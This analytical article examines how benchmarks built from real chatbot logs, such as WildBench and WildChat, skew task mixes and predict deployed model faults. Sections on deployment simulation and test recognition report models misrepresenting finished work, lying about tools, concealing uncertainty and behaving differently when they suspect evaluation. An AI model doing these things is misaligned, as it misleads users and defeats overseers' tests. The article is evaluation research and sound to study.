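Later work also gives some support to WildBench's grading. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers trained small models to reason before they reply, and checked the judge's WildBench verdicts with human raters. Like the judge, the raters preferred Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning to the version without it. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) says WildBench is harder to game than AlpacaEval because it has separate criteria for each task.

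### Agreement with human votes

WildBench's best-known results are its correlations with Arena's ratings, 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score. These correlations come from only six models, which Lin and colleagues list on the project's code page. They describe these as the top models, but one is Llama 3 8B, which was far from the top even in 2024.

| Model | Arena rating | WB-Reward | WB-Score | Arena-Hard |
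|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 1251 | 34.6 | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1232 | 20.1 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1213 | 21.0 | 60.4 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1187 | 7.2 | 55.5 | 46.8 |
| Mistral Large | 1158 | -10.5 | 54.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1144 | -14.6 | 45.7 | 20.6 |

Arena-Hard's correlation on the same six models is 0.91, but Arena-Hard and WB-Reward each put just one of the 15 pairs of models in the wrong order. Arena-Hard's correlation is lower mainly because its scores are unevenly spaced, with GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of the rest. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard and from about 0.86 to almost 1 for WB-Reward.

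Lin and colleagues also report results for 14 models, from Gemma 2B to GPT-4-Turbo:

| Benchmark | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, corrected for length | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| WB-Score | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, not corrected for length | 0.952 | 0.960 |

The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, and by this measure the WB-Score does worse than both older benchmarks. If AlpacaEval, even with its 20 recipes, ranks these models in nearly the right order, then the models are too far apart for the comparison to show which benchmark has the better choice of tasks.

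Lin and colleagues compared WildBench with Arena ratings based on votes on hard English prompts, which suits their aim of testing models on challenging requests. But a benchmark that kept the users' mix of tasks should also predict the ranking from ordinary votes, and a high correlation with votes on hard prompts can't show whether WildBench does.

### Whether the mix is natural

Lin and colleagues write that WildBench's tasks mirror the distribution in WildChat. They also call WildBench more balanced than AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each of which has more than half its tasks in one category. These claims are hard to reconcile, because WildChat isn't balanced. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 WildChat conversations, and 61.9% of the English ones opened with a request for writing help. Only 6.7% were about coding. A sample that mirrored this would be at least as lopsided as Arena-Hard,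 but toward writing.

Both claims could still be true, because the categories differ. WildBench has 12 categories and splits what Zhao and colleagues count as writing among creative writing, editing, role playing and perhaps brainstorming, so each of these could make up less than half of the total.

The overall score on WildBench's leaderboard is another matter. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a way of training models on conversations where users were dissatisfied, explains that this score is a weighted average over five groups of tasks. The weights can be worked out from the leaderboard of September 2024, which shows each model's overall score next to its five group scores. The numbers fit a weight of 1.25 for coding and for reasoning and planning, 1 for mathematics and data, 0.75 for information and advice, and 0.5 for creative tasks. For Llama 2 7B, for example,

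$$\frac{1.25(-6.8) + 1.25(15.4) + 1(-7.2) + 0.75(27.7) + 0.5(29.8)}{4.75} \approx 8.3$$

which is its published overall score. The table compares these weights, as percentages, with the WildChat sample. The categories match only roughly.

| Kind of task | Share of WildChat sample | Weight in WildBench's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and other creative tasks | 61.9% | 10.5% |
| Analysis, reasoning and planning | 13.6% | 26.3% |
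| Coding | 6.7% | 26.3% |
| Factual questions and advice | 6.3% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics and data | 6.1% | 21.1% |

Coding therefore counts for about four times its share of WildChat, and writing for about a sixth of its share there. Coding still counts for less than half its share of Arena-Hard.

The choice of weights can change the order of models. DeepSeek-V2-Coder, a programming model, scores 45.7 overall, slightly above Mistral Nemo's 44.4. Weighted by WildChat's task shares, Mistral Nemo would score about 51 and DeepSeek-V2-Coder about 43. Mistral Nemo is therefore probably the better choice for people like WildChat's users, although the leaderboard ranks it lower.

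The weights make sense for telling models apart, because GPT-4o beats Llama 2 7B by 67 points on coding and by 29 on creative tasks, so a score that leans towards coding separates the models more. But this is the same argument as the one for keeping only demanding prompts, applied to categories instead of single prompts. An evaluator who wants the users' mix can ignore the overall score and combine the five group scores with other weights, which is impossible with a benchmark that has hardly any writing tasks.

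The earlier steps also change the mix of tasks, even without the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that 88.5% of the toxic user messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool were sexual. Many of these presumably asked for stories, so removing toxic conversations also removes many writing requests. The human reviewers later rejected almost a third of the 1,500 tasks, and if they rejected some categories more often than others, the mix changed again.

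Keeping one conversation per device gives someone who asked for 30 stories the same weight as someone who asked for one. This is reasonable if the aim is to represent people, but it makes the sample less representative of the traffic the service handled.

### Easy tasks within each category

Lin and colleagues drop the easy tasks before they balance the categories. If many writing requests are easy, this step removes them, and the sampling then fills the writing category with more demanding ones. Writing can end up with the right share of tasks even though those tasks are quite unlike what people usually ask for.

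Let $e$ be the share of easy tasks in a category, $s$ a model's average score on them and $h$ its average on the rest. The average over everything users ask in that category is

$$es + (1-e)h$$

while the benchmark reports $h$. Suppose that 70% of writing requests are small jobs, such as correcting a sentence. Model A scores 90 on these and 50 on long, complicated requests, and model B scores 80 and 55. A's average is 78 and B's is 72.5, so users would be better off with A, but the benchmark prefers B. Sampling by category can't correct this, because the easy tasks are no longer there to sample.

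Filtering out simple prompts probably removes a larger share of factual questions than of debugging requests. Requests to debug a program are seldom trivial, but many factual questions are as simple as asking for the capital of Australia, so the ones that remain must be unusual.

WildBench's tasks seem harder than those in a typical test. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated the complexity of prompts from 1 to 5, and WildBench averaged 4.31, compared with 3.85 for MT-Bench. Ordinary chatbot traffic is probably less demanding than WildBench's tasks.

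Which tasks count as easy also changes as models improve. The three models that rated the tasks date from early 2024 or before. Current models would presumably rate many of the 1,024 tasks as easy, so a new version built with the same rule would contain fewer everyday requests. Removing only greetings and nonsense would avoid this drift and better preserve the users' mix of tasks, but good models would tie on more tasks.

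### Upkeep and use since 2024

Lin and colleagues planned to update WildBench regularly. They released version 1 in March 2024 and version 2 in May 2024, but the leaderboard was still on version 2 in March 2026, and the published collection of models' answers had not changed since August 2024. In November 2025 the code page still listed models as waiting to be tested, including some, such as Gemma 2, that had been on the leaderboard for more than a year.

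Other researchers have kept using WildBench. Stanford CRFM includes it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for running many benchmarks in the same way, though HELM is now in maintenance mode. A Stanford database with results for 71 models lists WildBench as not saturated, meaning that the top models can still score higher.

Much of the recent use is in research on training small models. *DRIFT*, for example, reports that its method raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.7 to 51.7. Because that score gives creative tasks so little weight, the gain is weaker evidence than it seems that WildChat's own users would have noticed an improvement.

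A separate problem is that the test is public. Zhao and colleagues held conversations back from WildChat so that developers who trained on it would not also train on the test. Most of those conversations may still be private, but Lin and colleagues have put about 2,300 examples on Hugging Face for anyone to download, more than twice the number in the benchmark. They also offer 62,500 answers, about as many as the leaderboard's 61 models would produce on 1,024 tasks. Developers can leave the test out of their training data, but outsiders can't easily check whether they did.

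Models trained on WildChat may do well on WildBench only because they have practised on similar requests. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* provides a partial check. A Llama model trained on WildChat prompts scored 38.1 on WildBench, compared with 35.5 after training on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts from other sources. The gap was larger on AlpacaEval, at 52.3 to 47.3. If the gain came mainly from familiarity with WildChat's users, we would expect it to be largest on WildBench.

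### Later benchmarks from real requests

Later researchers have adopted WildBench's checklist more readily than its attempt to keep the users' mix of tasks. Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *WILDIFEVAL*, built a large test of one kind of request, for text that has to meet specific requirements. Its 7,523 tasks come from opening messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed coding tasks along with toxic and non-English ones, used Llama 3.1 405B to identify such requests among the remaining messages, and kept the 10% it classified with the most confidence.

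GPT-4o split each request into its requirements. For example, a 100-word summary of computer science for a high school student must be the right length and suit the reader. A judge then decided whether the answer met each requirement. The soft score is the share of requirements met, and the strict score counts only answers that meet them all. Tasks averaged 3.25 requirements, so a model can meet most requirements and still fail many tasks on the strict score. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all three in a three-part request only 73% of the time. Even the strongest of the 14 models tested failed at least one requirement in roughly a quarter of the tasks.

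Such yes-or-no questions are easier to check than a grade from 1 to 10, and the requirements come from real users. But Lior and colleagues found that some of the requests with the most requirements were attempts to trick the chatbot into toxic or controversial statements, so choosing complicated requests can bring back some of the junk that the toxicity filter was supposed to remove.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) extends the idea from users' tasks to their preferences. In its test, WildChat UserEval, a judge summarises the kind of answer a user prefers, based on their earlier messages, and uses the summary to choose between two new replies. This could help with writing in particular, where a good answer for one person may be too long or too formal for another. But the method needs enough history from the same person, which WildBench's rule of one conversation per device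 would discard.

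## The case for sampling conversations as they are

Zheng and colleagues left the repeated and low-quality messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M so that the dataset would reflect real use. The argument is that chatbots have to deal with greetings, half-finished questions and pasted text every day, so a test without them doesn't measure how chatbots behave in use.

An unfiltered log still reflects only one website's traffic. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, two of the groups contained many copies of the same template. They suspected that scripts had submitted the copies in batches, and warned that the topics might not match real-world topics.

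However, some of the mess is a normal part of a chatbot's work. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) concerns messages in which someone pastes in a long block of text and types a request underneath. An automated search of English opening messages in WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M found 64,229 candidates, and a language model judged that 20,348 had this form. Two people checked 100 of those and agreed with the model on 94 and 93 of them, respectively. These counts don't show how common such messages are, but a filter that keeps only tidy prompts could remove many of them.

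How far a filter distorts a rate depends on where the faults are. Suppose that it removes a share $f$ of the conversations, and that these contain a share $q$ of all the faults. If the true rate is $r$, the rate in the remaining conversations is

$$r' = r\,\frac{1-q}{1-f}$$

In the WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting. If a model never fails in these conversations, removing them raises every measured failure rate by only about 3%. Removing toxic conversations can change the results far more. The standard version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out about a third of the full corpus as toxic. If 90% of a model's violations of its rules on sexual content occur in those conversations, the violation rate measured on the standard version would be about 15% of the rate in the full corpus.

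Some researchers filter lightly and then sample at random. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with 478,498 English WildChat conversations, excludes immediate refusals and conversations labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and randomly samples 100,000 of the rest. This is reasonable for studying everyday failures, but the sample can't show how often a chatbot mishandles a request that is too ambiguous to classify.

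### Predicting faults from a company's own traffic

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model writes the next reply in real conversations and a judge counts the faults. The method depends on leaving the mix of conversations unchanged. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, most of them faults such as disallowed sexual content or claiming to have finished a task without doing so. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

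The simulation was compared with Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had previously made models misbehave. This is close to a direct test of selected prompts against a representative sample. In 13 cases, the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the selected prompts did so in seven.

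For example, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3. On the selected prompts, however, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. GPT-5.1 had apparently become worse on the hardest cases but better on the ones people usually brought to it.

The overall comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six wrong predictions from the selected prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the selected prompts on that topic, and Williams and colleagues counted the resulting ties as wrong predictions. Without extremism, the simulation gets nine of ten predictions right, and the selected prompts get seven.

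Assuming that each rate would stay the same was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than this assumption did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of 11 categories. This is still useful, because a developer most needs a forecast when a rate is about to change.

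OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4. Because the conversations and the model were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with perfectly simulated conditions, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

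Even OpenAI's sample leaves out part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so their forecasts cover only the remaining conversations.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace that data. The five models were o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 19 categories, 11 covered disallowed content and eight covered what they call misalignment, such as lying about tools or hiding uncertainty. They compared each category's rate on about 100,000 WildChat conversations with its rate in production, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

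The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.65, and the best-fit line had a slope of 1.2. Since the rates span four orders of magnitude, both figures presumably refer to logarithms. If so, a tenfold difference in one set goes with a 16-fold difference in the other. The correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Forecasts from OpenAI's own conversations had a correlation of 0.91, though for a somewhat different set of models and categories.

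Sheahan and Carroll also report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). If the prediction from WildChat is 20 cases per 100,000 replies, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 220. Predictions this rough can separate common faults from very rare ones, but they can't show whether a new model produces a fault twice as often as the old one.

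Most errors were smaller than that. Williams and colleagues found that estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a mean factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Sheahan and Carroll report a mean factor of 3.6 across all five models for the misalignment categories alone.

The mean error of 3.6 depends on a judge that can read the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. Without the reasoning, the mean error rose only to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the judge could no longer see uncertainty that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

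An evaluator may care more about how models rank on a particular fault. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category, once by their WildChat rates and once by their production rates. The mean rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57. With five models, swapping first and third place lowers a perfect correlation to 0.6 and puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order. The WildChat rankings therefore put roughly seven pairs in ten in the right order, compared with five for guessing. Williams and colleagues report 63.9% for their three models.

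Testing a model on WildChat can also reveal faults that were absent from the original conversations. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and it did so at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use. The old conversations evidently contained enough requests that trigger the behavior.

This worked even though 3% of the conversations were bare greetings and about 67% had two user turns or fewer, so supporters of unfiltered sampling can reasonably say that the junk did not ruin the estimates. But Sheahan and Carroll didn't repeat the test on a cleaned sample, so nobody knows whether cleaning would have made the estimates better or worse. Removing the greetings would have changed the rates by about 3%, far less than the errors of a factor of two or more. The age of the conversations and the unusual people who took part probably matter much more.

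### The rarest faults a sample can show

In a sample of 100,000 replies, the lowest nonzero rate an evaluator can observe is one case, or 0.001%. A fault that occurs at that rate has about a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of not appearing in the sample, compared with 5% for a fault three times as common. An evaluator who finds exactly one case still knows very little about the true rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.00003% to 0.006%.

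Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they searched about 700,000 production conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would find any new fault that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new faults and wanted a 95% chance of missing none, which requires a 99.5% chance of finding each one. To appear at least ten times that reliably, a fault must be common enough to produce about 20 cases on average, a rate of 0.00286%. This is only slightly below the 0.003% at which Sheahan and Carroll had a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, even though Williams and colleagues had seven times as many conversations.

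Some serious failures may be far rarer. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that even a one-in-a-million failure will rarely come up in testing but will almost certainly happen after release.

Here a purely random sample is wasteful, because most of its conversations have almost no chance of provoking the failure. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for it. If conversations of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of real traffic and a share $v_k$ of the test, each reply to one of them gets the weight $w_k/v_k$. The estimated rate is

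$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_{k(i)}}{v_{k(i)}}\,y_i$$

where $k(i)$ is the kind of conversation that reply $i$ belongs to, and $y_i$ is 1 if the reply shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that questions about weapons are 1% of traffic and half of the test. Each fault in a reply to one of them then counts as 0.02 of a fault. An evaluator can choose many difficult prompts in this way and still estimate an ordinary rate, provided that the true shares are known and no kind of conversation is missing. If a filter has removed one kind completely, $v_k$ is zero and no weight can bring it back.

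A failure can also be rare because a model responds badly to the same prompt only once in many attempts. Pernice and Aranguri mixed the model with a less safe version of itself, which let them estimate rare behaviours of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with 30 times fewer replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes another method, based on importance sampling, which also draws rare cases more often and then corrects for it. Neither method helps if the sample doesn't include the prompt that would cause the failure.

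### Faults in agentic work

WildChat did much worse on six of the eight misalignment categories, which Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents:

- misrepresenting whether work is complete
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They say that the "raw multiplicative errors" for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. They don't define "raw", and the figure can't use the same measure as the mean error of 3.6. A multiplicative error is at least 1, so if six categories had errors 37 times larger, the mean for all eight misalignment categories would be at least 28. A second measure, which allows for chance in rare events, also showed significantly worse predictions for the six. WildChat is clearly weaker here, but it's hard to say by how much.

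The likely reason is that WildChat has few of the situations in which these faults arise. For example, someone who asked GPT-3.5 for a poem in 2023 gave it no tools, so it couldn't lie about using them. Sampling such conversations without a filter preserves their proportions but can't add long tasks with files, searches and commands. Predictions might be even worse for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because such tasks are much more common there than in ChatGPT, where the production rates were measured.

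Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have extended the simulation to agents. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions from the company's own staff and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. This model had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated ending side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time.

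OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many high-severity warnings for that model as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't repeat the simulation. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public collections of agent sessions against private data, as they did for WildChat.

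### The comparison with Petri

OpenAI also can't see other companies' production data, so Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare models from different developers. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults to look for. A model's score was the share of its replies in which the judge found a problem.

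Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. Petri uses a language model to create a situation and carry on a long conversation with the model under test, trying to provoke deception, resistance to oversight or other serious misbehaviour. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both.

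That is surprisingly close for two such different tests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations:

- Ordinary faults on WildChat may reflect a broad tendency that also shows up in high-stakes situations. A cheap sample of everyday conversations would then reveal something about dangerous behaviour.
- Petri's overall score may itself depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, poor judgement about refusals or too much willingness to comply. The two tests would then agree because both measure general quality, and the agreement would say little about rare, serious failures.

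They don't know which explanation is right, and a third factor could add to either. Scores on both tests improved over time, so newer models would tend to rank above older ones on each, even if the tests measured different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative. In the production test, where the models were more alike and each fault had its own ranking, the correlation was only 0.57.

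The judge may also favour models from its own company. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same order for the 15 models, with a correlation of 0.971. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's models.

Still, the comparison weakens the claim that ranking models requires demanding prompts. Sheahan and Carroll got a sensible ranking from prompts they had not selected for difficulty, using 20 times as many as Arena-Hard has. But they ranked the models by faults, and ordinary prompts may be much less useful for comparing how well the best models solve problems.

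### Models that recognise tests

Another reason to use real conversations is that models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better during them. To measure this recognition in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked the model whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

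| Conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

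Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a good grade without properly doing the task. GPT-5.2 recognised almost every artificial test but treated simulated conversations much like real ones.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In *SayDo* (2026), a test in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, though the two groups may differ in other ways. In one episode, the model suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the correct response, and carried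 out the dangerous instruction anyway.

The problem seems to be growing. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this made its tests of the model less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in the company's tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

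Models may recognize a test built from WildChat more easily than one built from recent production data. In the simulation in the table, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In WildChat, the earlier replies come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much a real coding session looked like a test. Rewriting the last reply, or even the last nine messages, barely reduced this effect. But at least half of WildChat's conversations have only one turn, so they contain no earlier reply that could reveal the test.

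Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the best at this in their families.

Some researchers would rather make artificial tests more lifelike, because a random sample of real conversations contains very few high-stakes situations. According to *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, edits to a set of scheming tests made them look only modestly more realistic to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ivanov reports more success with a later set called LURE, which he says models could not distinguish from production data.

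An experiment with Petri used WildChat as the standard of realism. Researchers gave Petri a tool for writing user messages, a language model that had been shown many WildChat prompts. They then had Petri test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A judge compared each audit with a real WildChat conversation in which the user was in an odd or vulnerable situation, and picked the artificial one. When the judge saw only the opening messages, it mistook Petri's message for the real one in 47% of comparisons with the tool and 23% without it, where guessing would give 50%. The tool made no improvement when the judge saw whole conversations.

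The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, the judge flagged unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%. But it still flagged scenarios that seemed designed to test for harm and conversations that developed too neatly. Real users drift off topic, repeat themselves and stop halfway, so a filter that removes disjointed conversations also removes some of the features that make real conversations hard to fake.

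Filtering doesn't necessarily make real prompts look artificial. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues included WildBench among their examples of real use, even though its prompts had passed through several filters. The kind of filter probably matters. GPT-5.2 seemed to identify tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and the real conversations it wrongly identified as tests were largely school assignments or people trying out the chatbot. BenchBuilder selects well-defined technical problems, and its question about the accelerating airplane could have come from a physics exam. Removing greetings and duplicates would barely change the share of exam-style questions, but keeping only demanding prompts could greatly increase it.

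## The case that the wrong users and years were sampled

Some researchers think the choice of filter matters less than who used these services and when. The argument has three steps:

1. A filter keeps some of the recorded conversations and drops the rest.
2. Many kinds of people and tasks hardly appear in the recordings.
3. A filtered corpus therefore lacks them too, however well the filter works.

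Someone who asks the ChatGPT app on their phone about a new medicine has probably never visited Hugging Face Spaces, so a collection gathered there would miss them. That reasoning is hard to dispute, and the disagreement is about how much is missing and whether an evaluator can correct for it.

### Who used the free services

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and that people in other jobs might use chatbots differently. People trying out a model presumably ask more riddles and test questions than people who need an answer.

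Zhao and colleagues say links to their service circulated on several Reddit forums, whose members may be over-represented in WildChat. They also suspect anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. But neither site required registration, so anonymity alone can't explain the difference.

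The users' background is a poor guide to what they asked. Zhao and colleagues expected users from IT to ask many coding questions, but only 6.7% of their English sample involved coding, and Gupta and colleagues found that more than a third of WildChat's English conversations involved fiction. About 30% of the IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, so many people probably used the free service as a substitute rather than to experiment.

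### The comparison with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson had access to logs from Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, and compared them with WildChat-4.8M. They took conversations from the English-language interface between January and September 2024, and left out anyone active before April so that most of the remaining users would be new. They then drew two samples:

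- To describe overall use, they took about 1,000 conversations from each day, 175,061 in total.
- To compare occasional and frequent users, they took about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations.

The study treated each IP address in WildChat as one user and dropped addresses that several people seemed to share. Occasional users were active on at most ten days, and frequent users on at least 26. GPT-4o-mini assigned every conversation one of nine purposes and one of 30 topics, some of which are shown in the table.

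| Topic | Copilot, occasional users | Copilot, frequent users | WildChat, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

To compare all the topics at once, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of topic $k$ in two sets of conversations, and $M_k$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

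$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets have the same mix. For topics, Hicke and Tomlinson report 0.28 between WildChat and Copilot's occasional users, and 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot's frequent users. For purposes, they report 0.34 and 0.26. The topic shares they publish give a divergence of about 0.085 between the two groups of occasional users, so the reported figures appear to be square roots of the divergence, which researchers also use as a distance. By the same calculation, creative writing accounts for more than 40% of that divergence and programming for about 14%.

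Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents "power users". Its users do seem to resemble power users in their tasks, but not in how often they used the service. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, report that nearly 95% of the users in the full version of WildChat-4.8M had a single conversation. Many of them may have used other chatbots every day, though, and a person whose IP address kept changing would count as several users. Removing WildChat's most active users would not correct the mix of tasks, because its occasional users have the same unusual interests.

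Copilot's conversations are also unusual, which accounts for some of the difference between the two sources. At the start of the study period, 62.4% of them were simple factual lookups, as one might expect from a chatbot on a search page.

### Comparisons with ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT is a better standard, since far more people use it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied a representative sample of its conversations at OpenAI. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations, and programming was a small share. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

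OpenAI also publishes usage statistics under the name Signals. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) sorted 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian IP addresses into OpenAI's categories and compared the results with the global Signals figures. In these categories, "doing" means the user wants the chatbot to produce something, "asking" means they want information or advice, and "expressing" covers chat and personal reflection without a clear request.

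| Category | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |

People in this part of WildChat asked for advice far less often than ChatGPT users do. But the table compares one country with the whole world, and Ma and colleagues warn against treating it as a controlled comparison. They also count academic tasks as work, while another classifier might count them as personal. Even OpenAI's two figures for the share of use that is work differ, with less than 30% in Chatterji and colleagues and 37.3% in Signals.

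The Australian label is doubtful too. Persian accounts for 11.3% of these conversations and Yoruba for 3.1%, far more than the share of Australia's population that speaks either language. Ma and colleagues see this as evidence of a multilingual society, but some of the traffic may have come from scripts or from people in other countries using a VPN.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a manuscript with the same title as OpenAI's study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. They then ran the same classifier on these histories and on WildChat. Programming made up 34.4% of the Indian conversations in WildChat and 7.6% of those in the collected histories. For Brazil, the figures were 17.3% and 2.4%.

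Both sides of this comparison have biases. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used only WildChat users with at least ten conversations, a small minority. The donors came from Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which draws on the same histories, calls the donors a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers took whoever was willing. People who earn money online may use ChatGPT differently from other people, but that would hardly explain a fourfold or sevenfold difference.

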